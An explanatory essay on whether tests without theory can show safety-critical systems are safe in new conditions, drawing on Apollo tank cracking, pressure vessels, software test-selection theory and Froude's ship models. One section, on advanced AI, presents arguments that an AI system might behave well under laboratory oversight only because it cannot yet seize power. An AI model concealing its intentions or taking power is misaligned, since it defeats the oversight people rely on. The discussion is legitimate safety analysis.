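# Testing without theory: can tests alone show that a safety-critical system is safe in new conditions?

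## What tests and theories can each tell an engineer

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, a bridge, a reactor or a high-pressure gas tank, is one whose failure can kill people or cause comparable harm. Somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough before it goes into use, and again whenever its use changes. Engineers can test the system, and they can predict how it should behave from what they know of its materials and mechanisms. Most projects do some of both. People have long disagreed about how far testing can replace understanding, and the disagreement matters most when the system is about to face new conditions.

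NASA has used layered carbon-steel pressure vessels since the 1950s. Many predate the requirements of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) pressure-vessel code, and according to *A Critical Initial Flaw Size Analysis Approach for Cleavage Fracture*, they come from a time when fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks spread, was in its early stages. Several of the steels are at risk of cleavage fracture, a sudden brittle splitting, at temperatures within the operating range of NASA's sites. Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to approve one of these vessels for full pressure on a morning colder than any it has been loaded in before. The vessel has passed its pressure tests and has been in service for decades, and the engineer has to judge how much that record shows about its safety at the new temperature.

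The vessel's *operating conditions* are the range of inputs, loads and surroundings it meets in use, and how often each occurs. *Novel conditions* are those that neither this system nor a close relative has met before. If a sister vessel had run for thirty years at a colder site, the cold morning would be new to this vessel but not novel. A *test* is a trial of the system, or of a part or model of it, under chosen conditions. A *theory* is an account of how the system works that predicts its behaviour in cases not yet observed. *Pure testing* means judging a system only by its observed behaviour, with no model of why it behaves that way.

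A pressure vessel can satisfy ASME's code without ever having held its test pressure at the coldest temperature its design allows. JOIFF's *Hydro test failures* (2002), an incident report for industrial fire services, explains that the code recommends keeping the metal at least 30°F warmer than that temperature during a pressure test, to avoid breaking the vessel.

### Three jobs for a test

Engineers ask tests to do at least three different things, and the arguments about testing go wrong when people run them together.

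Tests can find faults. In a proof test, engineers load a component beyond anything it should meet in service. *Significant Issues in Proof Testing* (Chell, McClung and colleagues, 1994) describes this as a well-established way to screen out defects in material and manufacture. TWI, a British welding-research organisation, describes a 167-tonne ammonia converter designed to run at a pressure of 35 N/mm² and a temperature of 120°C. The proof test called for 48 N/mm² at ambient temperature, but the vessel broke at 34 N/mm², below its working pressure. Engineers could tell from this result, without a theory of fracture, that the vessel should not be shipped, even though the test was far colder than service.

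Tests can also estimate how often failures occur. The conditions matter more here, because a count made in testing carries over to use only if the test is *representative*, that is, if it resembles use in every respect that affects failure. *A Case History of Titanium Stress Corrosion in Nitrogen Tetroxide* (Johnson, Kappelt and Korb, 1966) describes how NASA and its contractors met this problem in 1965. The Apollo spacecraft's titanium tanks held nitrogen tetroxide, the oxidiser that burns with the rocket fuel. After one small tank failed a 30-day trial, Bell Aerosystems tested ten more, as a sample of production, to see whether the failure was a one-off. Four burst within 43 hours of reaching temperature and pressure. Meanwhile North American Aviation, the prime contractor, tested tanks and small metal samples in California at the same stress and temperature, in oxidiser bought to the same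 military specification. None failed, and the number of unbroken samples eventually passed 300. Both counts were sound, but they measured failure under different conditions, and for some time nobody could tell what the difference was.

Engineers must still predict behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested. North American had already tried to do this. Before approving the alloy, it tested samples across water content, exposure time, welding, surface finish, contact with other metals, temperatures up to 140°F and stresses up to 90 per cent of yield, and in September 1963 it reported no serious problem. In early 1964 two large Apollo tanks withstood 30 days at maximum operating stress. Jackson, Boyd and Staehle recorded after the first burst that engineers had until then believed titanium and its alloys compatible with the oxidiser. Inferring from the tested cases that the next tank would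 hold seemed as safe as such inferences get, but the conditions had changed without anyone noticing, and the inference failed.

The parties disagree mainly about prediction. Hardly anyone denies that tests find faults. Most would also agree that counting works where the test represents actual use, and there they mostly dispute how much counting is enough. But new conditions, by definition, supply no cases to count. An engineer needs a further assumption to draw conclusions about them from the cases tested, such as what software testing calls a *test-selection hypothesis*. The parties disagree about where that assumption may come from.

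### Grades of theory

A "theory" can be anything from a numerical rule of thumb to an equation, so demanding one means little until someone specifies how developed it must be.

Rules of thumb are at the low end. The US military's facilities criteria, *UFC 3-430-07*, contain one for vessels that yield, or stretch permanently, during a pressure test. If an inspector then examines the vessel and finds it in satisfactory condition, its maximum working pressure is set at half the pressure at which it yielded. The inspector can apply this rule without knowing why half is the right fraction, but nothing in the rule indicates when a case differs from those its makers had in mind.

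A fitted curve summarises measurements and lets an engineer read off values between them. During the Apollo investigation, several laboratories tested hundreds of samples to relate the time before cracking to temperature, hoping that cooler tanks would solve the problem. They got what Johnson and colleagues call a "rather unreliable relationship". The curve was also so steep that a small error in the predicted temperature of a spacecraft on the moon would have caused a large error in the predicted life of its tanks. NASA kept the curve as a backup and looked for another way to prevent the cracking.

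An engineer with a causal model knows what to change and what will follow. The investigators arrived at only a limited one. Bell's staff suspected chlorine and removed it from the oxidiser with a solution of silver nitrate in water, and the cracking stopped. North American's staff suspected that they were accidentally protecting their samples, so they made an exceptionally pure oxidiser, and the cracking started. Nitric oxide explained both results. Traces of it in the California oxidiser had prevented the cracks, and at Bell the water had reacted with the oxidiser to release some, so the treatment worked even though chlorine was not the cause. NASA then wrote a new specification requiring 0.4 to 0.8 per cent nitric oxide, although by its own engineers' account it still had no real understanding of how nitric oxide prevented the cracking.

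A quantitative law goes further, because it ties measured quantities together across conditions. The one that matters for vessels is the fracture criterion of George Irwin, a founder of fracture mechanics. A crack of size $a$ in metal under stress $\sigma$ produces a stress intensity

$$K = F\sigma\sqrt{\pi a},$$

where $F$ depends on the shape of the part and the crack. The metal fractures when $K$ reaches a limit, the toughness $K_{IC}$, which engineers measure on samples and which depends on temperature. A component that survives a proof test therefore cannot contain a crack larger than the one that would have broken it. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, a manual on structures that must tolerate cracks, works through an example with a cracked hole. To guarantee that no crack exceeds 0.05 inches, the proof stress must be 1.23 times the operating stress at room temperature,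 but only 1.08 times at −40°F, since the colder metal is less tough and the same crack breaks it sooner.

In the handbook's other example, the owners of a steel vessel that works at 2,000 psi want to know what pressure to test it at each year to show that it will last until the next test. A crack 0.245 inches deep would take about a year to grow through the 0.4-inch wall, and a twofold margin on life reduces the permissible depth to 0.20 inches. Irwin's criterion then gives the pressure that would burst the vessel if it had a deeper crack, which is roughly 3,200 psi on the handbook's figures. The crack growth rates used here come from fitted curves, and the handbook restricts the curve for fatigue to a stated range of stress intensity, so even this calculation is supported only within the range of the measurements behind it.

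The law still helps the engineer with the cold vessel a great deal. Nobody can safely test whether the whole vessel will hold, but the law replaces that question with two that people can investigate: how tough a sample of this steel is at that temperature, and how large a crack the vessel might contain. It would have helped little with the Apollo tanks, because such calculations account for the fluid's chemistry only through measured properties of the metal in that fluid. Nobody can deduce from Irwin's equation that a trace of nitric oxide matters.

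Pure testing is the opposite extreme from a law of this kind, and probably nobody has ever practised it in full. Somebody has to choose what to vary and what to record, and that choice rests on beliefs about what could make a difference. The military specification for the oxidiser, for example, set limits on water, chloride and solid particles but did not require anyone to measure nitric oxide. When Bell finally chilled samples to 0°F, the harmless oxidiser was green and the others were yellow, a difference that anyone with a reason to look could have seen.

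### Hume, Goodman and the next batch

The engineer's difficulty is an instance of a general problem in philosophy. In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, bread of a certain appearance has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf that looks like it to do the same. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish that assumption, because it is no contradiction to suppose that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to the future already relies on it. Hume thought that people make such inferences out of custom rather than reasoning, but he did not conclude that they should stop.

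Hume's argument counts against both sides in the dispute over testing. Irwin's law also rests on past experiments, so if the argument rules out projecting a test record to new conditions, it rules out projecting the law too.

Nelson Goodman's twentieth-century puzzle is more relevant to practice. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that this evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two lead to different predictions about the first emerald that anyone examines after the date. In reply to the objection that the definition of "grue" includes a date, Goodman argued that a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which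 swaps green and blue, would need a date to define "green". His solution was that people make predictions using "entrenched" terms, meaning those they have used successfully in many past predictions.

The Apollo tanks supply a version with nothing contrived about it. Consider two hypotheses that an engineer could have held in the spring of 1964:

- The alloy withstands nitrogen tetroxide that meets the military specification.
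- The alloy withstands nitrogen tetroxide that contains a trace of nitric oxide.

Until June 1964, the oxidiser both met the specification and contained nitric oxide, so every passed test supported both hypotheses equally. A purifying step introduced that month removed the nitric oxide but left the product within specification. The hypotheses then gave opposite predictions, and the second, based on nitric oxide, was right. Choosing by entrenchment would have favoured the wrong hypothesis, because everyone bought, analysed and reported the oxidiser by its specification.

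An engineer cannot tell from test results alone which similarities between the tested cases and the next one matter. NASA learned this again in October 1966, when a tank ruptured inside an Apollo spacecraft's service module while technicians were checking the propellant system with methanol. Johnson (1973), in *Apollo Experience Report*, says engineers had chosen methanol because it was safer than the toxic propellant, matched it in density and viscosity, and left no residue. A literature search had turned up no warning. Johnston, Johnson and colleagues, in *Stress-Corrosion Cracking*, later confirmed that methanol cracks the tank's alloy under stress. Matching density and viscosity made sense for a fluid that had to flow through the pipes, but those properties had no bearing on whether it would attack the metal.

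None of this shows that more theory would have prevented the tank failures. Johnson and colleagues drew two lessons from the nitrogen tetroxide case, and each side of the dispute could cite one of them. They wrote that compatibility data are good only for the precise conditions of the test, and that a realistic test of a component had exposed a problem that analysis would have missed. The first lesson can't be quite literally true, because each new case differs from the last in countless ways and no test would then apply to any of them. Engineers ignore nearly all of those differences, and they are nearly always right to do so.

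A practical engineer can reply to Goodman that nobody starts from a bare list of results. North American's programme varied stress, temperature and water because metallurgists already knew what tends to crack metal. Investigators had also known for years that titanium could react with strong oxidisers. In 1959 J. B. Rittenhouse had stopped titanium from cracking in fuming nitric acid by adding nitric oxide, though the Apollo teams made the connection only after their tanks had burst. Knowledge that falls well short of a theory can also point to a better test. NASA began taking samples from the flight supply before loading the spacecraft and testing them on stressed, already cracked pieces of the alloy. Its engineers then no longer had to know every property of a batch that might matter, because they were testing the batch itself. There is still dispute over how much background knowledge an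 engineer needs before test results can justify approval in novel conditions, and over where the knowledge behind reliable systems has in fact come from.

Those who put theory first argue that engineers cannot know which tests matter unless they understand how a system works, so passing tests, however many, does not show that the system is safe in new conditions. Those who trust testing and repair reply that people made much of the world's reliable technology by building it, watching it fail and fixing it, and that the theory came late or not at all. A third group credits this reliability mostly to small changes and long service, arguing that successful designs stayed so close to well-tried predecessors that they rarely met new conditions.

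## The case that theory must come first

The argument for putting theory first concerns the step from the cases an engineer has tested to the cases nobody has tested, and it goes like this:

1. A system can meet far more conditions than anyone can test.
2. A passed test is evidence about an untested case only if the two are alike in whatever causes failure.
3. What causes failure is a theoretical matter, because no list of test results contains it.
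4. So anyone who chooses tests, and concludes from them that a system is safe, relies on a theory, stated or not.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. A controller that reads temperatures in whole degrees from −40 to 60°C has 101 possible inputs if it has one sensor, and an engineer can try them all. With five sensors it has about ten billion possible combinations, which would take four months to test at a thousand tests a second. With ten sensors, testing at the same rate would take about 3.5 billion years. These figures assume that only the current readings matter, not the order in which they arrived. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, treats a complete set of tests as infinite in practice, even for simple programs.

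Premise 2 needs a qualification. If engineers draw tests at random from the conditions of actual use, in proportion to how often each occurs, they can estimate how often the system will fail in that use without knowing why it fails. Bernot, Bouaziz and Le Gall (1997) worked out a version for software in which passing the tests guarantees a certain level of confidence in the program. But such an estimate holds only for the conditions sampled, so it does not cover new ones.

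The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The two supplies of Apollo oxidiser support it, since both met the specification but only one cracked the metal. The makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, tested its cabin extensively but chose the wrong tests.

### The argument in software testing

The argument is most exact in software, where a tester can define a program's possible inputs and the right output for each. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. But Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, proved that a suitably structured test can show that a program has no errors. This exception depends on the tester's rule for picking test cases, which they called a criterion, such as "run every line of the program at least once."

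Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, puts their definitions into logical notation. Let $OK(d)$ mean that the program handles input $d$ correctly. A test $T$ is a set of inputs, and it succeeds if the program handles every one of them correctly. $C(T)$ means that the test satisfies the criterion $C$. A criterion is *reliable* if all the tests that satisfy it give the same verdict:

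$$C(T_1)\wedge C(T_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\big(\text{Success}(T_1)\Leftrightarrow \text{Success}(T_2)\big).$$

It is *valid* if, whenever the program gets some input wrong, at least one test that satisfies the criterion fails:

$$\neg OK(d)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists T\,\big(C(T)\wedge\neg\text{Success}(T)\big).$$

When a criterion is both valid and reliable, a single successful test that satisfies it proves the program correct. Suppose such a test has succeeded, yet the program has a fault. By validity, some other test satisfying the criterion must fail. But by reliability, the two tests must have the same result, so the program cannot have a fault.

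The proof is easy, but someone still has to show that the criterion is reliable and valid for the program in question. Bougé concludes that testing of this sort is a special case of proving. Running the cases is one part of such a proof, and the other is an argument about the criterion, which running more cases cannot supply. That argument is often out of reach. Zhu, Hall and May report in their 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, that William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements, and that researchers then looked for workable approximations.

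The survey also reports an odd 1980 result by Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand: for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. If a criterion is not valid, the program has a fault that no permitted test reveals. Every permitted test therefore succeeds, and because the results are consistent, the criterion is reliable. A rule for choosing tests can therefore give perfectly consistent results because it excludes every test that would reveal a fault.

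North American Aviation was in roughly this position with its titanium samples. Testing the metal in the oxidiser it had in California was a reliable criterion but not a valid one. A valid criterion was to test the metal in any oxidiser that met the military specification, but that was unreliable. Testing with more samples from the California supply could have made the engineers more confident, but it could not have made their criterion valid.

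Goodenough and Gerhart gave examples to show that testing every statement, every condition or even every path through a program is usually not enough. Half a century later, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of code written by language models, still starts from their two requirements and calls statement coverage a relatively weak criterion.

A very small program is enough to see why. Suppose it sets the highest pressure that operators may put into a vessel. The specification says 200 bar at 0°C or above and 100 bar below that. The program is one line:

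`if T >= 0 then limit = 200 else limit = 100`

The specification divides the temperatures into two classes, so the engineer runs one test from each. The program gives 200 at 20°C and 100 at −10°C, and both answers are right. If we add the hypothesis that the program is right for every temperature in a class whenever it is right for one, these two tests prove it correct at every temperature.

Suppose instead that the programmer had typed `T >= -5`. Both tests still pass, and together they run both branches of the program. Yet from −5 to −1°C the program allows 200 bar in a vessel that should hold no more than 100. The specification puts all temperatures below zero in one class, but the program handles some of them differently, so the hypothesis is false and the tests miss the fault.

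An experienced tester would have added a test at −1°C and caught the mistake. That choice also rests on a theory, if only the modest one that programmers often get boundaries wrong. This theory would not help with a program that used −30 as a code for "sensor disconnected" and set the limit to 200 whenever it saw that number. Somebody who had read the program would know to try −30, but somebody working from the specification would have no reason to choose it over other temperatures below zero.

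Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, gave hypotheses of this kind a general form. A tester who picks cases $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$ to check a property $P$ assumes at least that

$$P(\tau_1)\wedge P(\tau_2)\wedge\dots\wedge P(\tau_n)\;\Rightarrow\;\forall x\,P(x).$$

Testers usually leave this assumption unstated. The three authors wanted to state it openly and break it into simpler assumptions that people could judge. They call the hypothesis in the pressure example a *uniformity hypothesis*. They concede that it may look unreasonable, but it makes explicit what people often assume when they test. A *regularity hypothesis* is the assumption that a program that is right for every case up to a given size or complexity is also right for cases beyond it. An engineer makes a similar assumption when he has built sound bridges up to a certain span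 and infers that a longer one of the same pattern will stand. Regularity hypotheses matter more for new conditions because they extend beyond the tested range.

The less a tester assumes about a program, the more tests are needed. A tester who assumes almost nothing has to run every possible case, while one who assumes the program is correct need not run any. Every practical test plan lies between these extremes, so Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, treats choosing a finite set of tests as adopting further hypotheses about the program. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) lists the factors in this choice as some knowledge of the program, coverage of the specification and, in the end, cost. Of these, only knowledge of the program is a reason to think the hypotheses are true. A smaller budget means fewer tests and therefore a stronger hypothesis,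 whether or not anyone has grounds for it.

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre also show how easily a plausible hypothesis can be wrong. In one of their examples, a program checks whether a list of numbers is in order. By definition, a list is in order if its first number is no larger than its second and the rest of the list is in order. A tester who treats all numbers as interchangeable might choose the lists 5, 3 and 4, 2, 6. In both, the first pair is out of order and the rest is in order, so the tests cover only one of four possible combinations. A program that compared only the first two numbers would pass both tests but accept 1, 3, 2 as sorted.

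Their other example concerns the tester's observations rather than the inputs. A stack is a pile of items that a program can add to or remove from only at the top. Putting 1 on an empty stack should give the same result as putting on 1, then 2, then taking the 2 off. The obvious check is to compare the heights of the two stacks and then unpack both, comparing the top items as they come off. They wrote a faulty program that passes this check. It keeps a hidden count of additions since the last removal, and if there has been exactly one, it reports the height of the stack in place of the top item. Unpacking the stacks never puts the program in that state. But if the tester instead adds a 0 to each stack, the program reports 0 as the top item of one and 2 as the top item of the other.

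Comparing heights and tops would be sufficient if the program were a stack, but the test was supposed to establish whether it was one. The paper acknowledges that its own approach, which works from the specification alone, does not reveal the bug, and adds that any test based on the program's internal structure would find it. This case helps the theory-first side because the tester had a precise specification and a sensible plan, and lacked only knowledge of the program's internal structure.

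### What Froude's theory bought

In engineering, the most useful thing a theory provides is often a rule for turning a test result into a prediction. William Froude's work on ship models in the 1860s and 1870s is the classic example.

Shipbuilders at the time could not reliably predict how much power a new hull would need. Towing a small model was cheap, but nobody knew how to calculate the force needed to tow a ship from the force needed to tow its model, and eminent naval architects, including John Scott Russell, thought such experiments useless for this purpose. A committee of the British Association recommended towing full-sized ships instead, though Froude, a member, dissented.

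He treated a hull's resistance as the sum of two main parts, the friction of water along its surface and the drag from making waves, which takes energy. By towing models of different sizes, he found that a small hull and a large one of the same shape make matching wave patterns when their speeds are proportional to the square roots of their lengths. At such speeds, the wave-making resistance grows as the cube of the length. This is his *similarity law*, a rule for converting a model result into a prediction for the real thing.

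In modern notation, the wave resistance of a hull of length $L$ moving at speed $V$ is

$$R_w=\rho V^2L^2\,f\!\left(\frac{V}{\sqrt{gL}}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ depends on the shape of the hull. If the ship is $n$ times as long as the model and moves $\sqrt{n}$ times as fast, the fraction in brackets is the same for both, and so is $f$. The factor $V^2$ grows by $n$ and $L^2$ by $n^2$, so the resistance grows by $n^3$.

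A model at one-sixteenth scale has to be towed at a quarter of the ship's speed. To find the wave resistance of a 172-foot ship at 12 knots, the experimenter tows a model a little under 11 feet long at 3 knots and multiplies its wave resistance by $16^3$, or 4,096. If the model were towed at the ship's own speed of 12 knots, it would make the waves of a ship doing 48 knots.

Friction follows a different rule. It depends on speed multiplied by length, divided by the viscosity of the water. To match the ship's friction in the same water, a model one-sixteenth as long would have to travel sixteen times as fast, or 192 knots, but to match the ship's waves it would have to travel at 3 knots. No single run can do both, so no towing test of this model in water can fully represent the ship, however carefully it is done.

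Froude got around this by measuring friction separately. He towed planks of various lengths and surfaces, thin enough to make hardly any waves. From those results he calculated the friction on the model, subtracted it from the model's total resistance, scaled up the remainder as wave resistance, and added the friction he expected on a surface as long as the ship's.

An invented example shows how much the separation matters. Suppose the model meets 5 pounds of resistance at 3 knots, of which 2 pounds are friction. Multiplying the other 3 pounds by 4,096 gives 12,288 pounds for the ship. A modern formula for smooth surfaces gives about 4,300 pounds for the ship's friction, roughly half of what multiplying by 4,096 would give. This is because friction per unit of area grows more slowly than the square of the speed and also falls as the surface gets longer. The total is about 16,500 pounds. Multiplying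 all 5 pounds by 4,096 would give 20,480 pounds, nearly a quarter too much.

In 1871 the Admiralty let Froude check the method at full size. HMS Active towed HMS Greyhound, a sloop about 172 feet long, from the end of a boom projecting from Active's side, so that Greyhound moved through undisturbed water while an instrument recorded the pull on the rope. The ship's resistance rose with speed much as Froude had predicted from tests of a one-sixteenth model. The measured values were somewhat higher than the prediction for a smooth hull, and he attributed the difference to the roughness of the ship's copper sheathing. Because that allowance gave him some freedom in fitting the totals, the agreement in how steeply resistance rose is better evidence for his law.

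Froude's theory changed which test was worth doing. It led him to a speed that nobody would have chosen for realism, and showed which part of the measurement would not carry over to a full-size ship and what he had to measure separately to correct for that. More towing tests without the theory would have produced more measurements but no way to use them.

### The argument applied to advanced AI

The theory-first argument has become prominent in debates about AI systems more capable than people. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. It takes place in a world with aircraft but without Newton's mechanics or calculus. Beth, a researcher, worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket to reach the moon. Alfonso thinks the obvious answer is to point the nose at the moon, go up,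 and let the pilot correct the course.

Beth suspects that steering fins may stop working at great heights, so that a pilot who was badly off course could not turn back. Fins work by pushing against air. Alfonso is confident because pilots have corrected their course many times, but always in air, and a thousand more such flights would not show whether fins work without it. We need a theory of how fins work to see that air is the condition that matters, and that weather, altitude records and the pilots' skill are irrelevant.

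Beth's group spends its time on a problem that looks irrelevant: how fast a cannonball must leave an ideal cannon, on a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere, to circle the planet for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the moon by cannon. She replies that anyone who could really land a rocket on the moon would find this problem easy, so it is alarming that her group cannot solve it. With Newton's mechanics the solution takes one line. The acceleration that keeps the ball on a circle of the Earth's radius $R$ must equal the acceleration of gravity, so $v^2/R=g$ and

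$$v=\sqrt{gR}\approx 7.9\ \text{km/s}.$$

A ball fired horizontally from level ground comes down if it is slower than a certain speed. Gunners who tested every cannon they had would find that each faster shot landed a little further away. Their table of ranges would give them no reason to expect that a ball fired above that speed never lands.

The dialogue explains the argument better than it supports it. Readers already know that Newton was right and that a moon flight needs orbital mechanics, so the comparison can make the claim about AI seem equally certain. Beth also claims more than the four premises support. They imply that nobody knows which flights are relevant to a moon shot, which is a reason for doubt, but she puts a merely plausible plan's chance of success at roughly zero. That also requires assuming that nearly all trajectories miss, and whether the target is similarly small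 for advanced AI is a separate dispute.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the case without the allegory. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023) says that AI researchers once tried to understand minds, and that most now train enormous networks without knowing how they work. His main example is a country that is thinking of making a man called Bob its dictator. The citizens first make him mock-dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses his power. He behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the real job, which they can't do once he commands the army. Commanding the army changes his chances of getting away with abuse, and his good behaviour may have depended on those chances.

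More mock dictatorships would have the same defect. Soares thinks researchers will face this problem with any AI system capable of seizing power, because a system in the laboratory does not yet have a real opportunity to do so. They could simulate an opportunity, but Soares argues that they would need a theory of cognition to know whether the simulation puts the system in the same state as a real opportunity would. As with Froude, the test is still necessary, and the theory is used to select and interpret it.

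Soares's example itself relies on a small theory, which is that Bob's conduct depends on what he can get away with. If Bob behaved well out of habit, the town would be a fair test of him. People know enough about other people to take the worry seriously, and Soares extends it to AI because he expects powerful systems to pursue outcomes much as people do. A critic who doubts this has less reason to think that the laboratory differs from the world in the way that matters, but is then relying on a different theory about the same systems.

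Soares does not believe that a theory would make things safe either. Newtonian mechanics predicted a huge range of observations, but it would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A new theory of cognition that agreed with all the laboratory data could fail in the same way the first time anyone relied on it. Soares thinks people may not get to learn from such a failure, aοncern John Wentworth shares in his writing on iterative design. He advises people to stop building these systems and look for another route. If they do go ahead, he thinks they should choose the least ambitious task that would serve, because an imperfect theory may be good enough for a modest task, as Newtonian mechanics is for putting a satellite into orbit.

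### How much theory is enough?

The four premises don't specify how good the theory must be. If a hunch about where programmers make mistakes counts as a theory, the conclusion is true but has little practical effect, because every competent tester already has hunches. If only a mature, well-confirmed theory counts, the conclusion would matter in practice, but premise 3 looks false, since engineers have often chosen good tests with much less. Critics of the theory-first view can therefore accept the argument if hunches count, and still deny that it gives anyone a reason to wait for a better theory.

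Froude's work is good evidence for their view. He could not calculate a hull's wave resistance from its shape, but he only needed to know how that resistance changed with size, because he could measure the rest on a model. He also treated friction and wave-making as independent, which is an approximation. NASA relied on even less theory when it specified nitric oxide in its oxidiser without understanding how the additive prevented cracks. The tester of the pressure program does not need to understand the whole controller, only to know that the code branches on temperature and where it does so.

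Tests can also produce the partial theory. Froude got his rule for speeds by towing models of different sizes, and his figures for friction by towing planks. A reader who replied to Soares's essay made the same point about the Wright brothers, who started from published aerodynamics, found much of it wrong, and collected their own data with gliders. The formal theory of software testing allows for this too. According to the overview *Formal Methods for Software Testing*, making the hypotheses explicit helps people decide what else to prove, test or monitor. For example, once the engineer has written down "the program treats all temperatures below zero alike", anyone can check it.

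Defenders of theory reply that the checking needs a hypothesis too. Suppose the engineer tries −1, −20 and −40°C and gets the right answer each time. Those results support the claim about temperatures below zero only if the program behaves the same way at the temperatures in between, which is another uniformity hypothesis over smaller classes. Further tests make the classes smaller but never remove the assumption, so something other than test results has to support it. That could be a look at the code, long experience with similar programs, or a law of physics confirmed elsewhere.

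This reply is correct, but it supports the theory-first side less than it may seem to. Froude's supporters never claimed that he worked from results alone. The two sides can usefully argue about whether the knowledge that ends the regress still applies once conditions change, and that depends on how they change. When Froude went from a model to a ship, the water and gravity stayed the same while size and speed changed, and his theory was about the effects of size and speed. The engineer with the cold pressure vessel is in a similar position, because fracture mechanics accounts for temperature through toughness, which engineers can measure. North American's engineers also had partial knowledge, but their variables did not include the ingredient that changed.

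A partial theory is therefore enough if it covers the way in which the new conditions differ from the old, but an engineer may not know in advance whether it does. The best available check is to use the theory to predict something nobody has yet observed, as far towards the new conditions as is safe, and then test the prediction. Froude did this with Greyhound. Soares suggests something similar for AI. Researchers would show that they understood a trained network by writing programs by hand that do parts of its work, and by finding its strange failures through analysis before anyone runs into them. Success would be good evidence of understanding, but it would come from laboratory systems. To repeat the Greyhound trial on the system that worries Soares, somebody would have to give it a real chance to take power and see what it did.

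## The case that testing and repair are enough

Steam engines had been driving mills, ships and locomotives for decades before a sound theory of heat engines arrived around 1850. In the late 1820s Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer who had built some of the first high-pressure steam engines, was puzzled by reports from the mines. Some engines did twice the work of others in apparently the same circumstances, and high-pressure engines far outperformed low-pressure ones. In a letter reproduced by Grace's Guide, a history of British industry, he complained that no existing theory could explain this. Since the engines worked, he concluded that the theories were defective and that "nothing but practice" would show where the difference lay.

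People who trust testing and repair think this order of events is common, and that engineers can live with it. They argue that a prototype contains every variable, including those that engineers forgot to put in their calculations, so it can fail for a real reason that nobody had thought of. They can grant the theory-first side's point that no list of test results contains the cause of a failure, because an engineer often needs only a change that makes the failure stop. NASA, for example, used nitric oxide to stop its tanks from cracking without needing to know the cause.

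A prototype contains every variable, but only at the value it has on the day of the test. In the case of these tanks, the California oxidiser happened to contain nitric oxide. On this view, engineers should therefore create the new conditions on purpose. They should build the real thing, or something close to it, test it until it breaks, repair it and repeat. How far this can replace understanding depends on how much of the new situation they can reproduce.

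### Measuring what nobody can calculate

Testing can be systematic. *What engineers know and how they know it* (Vincenti, 1990) describes *parameter variation*, which engineers use when they need numbers that no theory can supply. They list the variables that define a device and its working conditions, change one while holding the others fixed, measure the performance, and move on to the next. They put the results into tables or charts, and a designer who needs a value between two measured ones interpolates.

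Vincenti's main example is a series of propeller tests that William Durand and E. P. Lesley ran at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926. Aircraft designers of the time had theories of the propeller, but could not rely on them to choose between two similar blades. According to Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, the two men systematically altered the features that defined the shape of the blades, along with the speed of the airstream and the speed of rotation. For each setting they needed the propeller's thrust $T$ and the torque $Q$ required to turn it. The efficiency is the useful power divided by the power supplied,

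$$\eta=\frac{TV}{2\pi nQ},$$

where $V$ is the speed of the air and $n$ the number of turns per second.

An early report covered 48 model propellers. Five features of shape can produce that many combinations if one has three settings and the other four have two each. Changing one feature at a time from a single starting shape would require only seven models, but would not show whether a wide blade that works well at one pitch also works well at another.

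The method did not require a theory of why one blade beats another, but it did borrow some theory. Somebody had to decide which features defined a blade, and Durand and Lesley also needed a similarity law, a relative of Froude's rule for ships, to apply results from small models to real aircraft. For a propeller of diameter $D$ in air of density $\rho$, the law is

$$T=\rho n^2D^4\,f\!\left(\frac{V}{nD}\right),$$

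where $f$ depends on the blade's shape. It saves an enormous amount of work, because airspeed, rotation and size no longer need separate tables. Suppose a nine-foot propeller turns 30 times a second on an aircraft flying at 135 feet a second. The fraction $V/nD$ is 0.5. A three-foot model turning at the same rate has the same value in a wind of 45 feet a second, so the experimenter can measure its thrust and multiply by $3^4$, or 81.

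But the large propeller's tips move at about 850 feet a second, roughly three-quarters of the speed of sound, while the model's tips move at about 280. The law assumes that the air does not compress appreciably, which becomes less accurate as the tips approach the speed of sound. A designer could not learn this from a table of results from slow models. Someone who knew how air behaves at high speed could say where the table was likely to become inaccurate, and so could someone who had flown the full-size propeller.

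In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (1926), Durand and Lesley compared five full-size propellers, flown on a VE-7 biplane, with wind-tunnel models of the same form. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used the model results to examine whether the usual physical explanation of propellers was sound, and found a straight-line relation between the speed of the slipstream and that of the blade tips in flight conditions. Here measurement came first and helped to improve the theory, as the empiricist would expect. But interpolating in a table is a modest kind of prediction, because it stays within the range of conditions already measured.

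### The F-1 engine

The F-1 rocket engine is a harder case, because its designers had to fix a destructive fault that nobody could predict. Five of these engines lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that sent astronauts to the moon. Each burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. The propellants entered through the injector, a metal plate a metre across whose holes aimed jets of liquid at one another to break them into spray.

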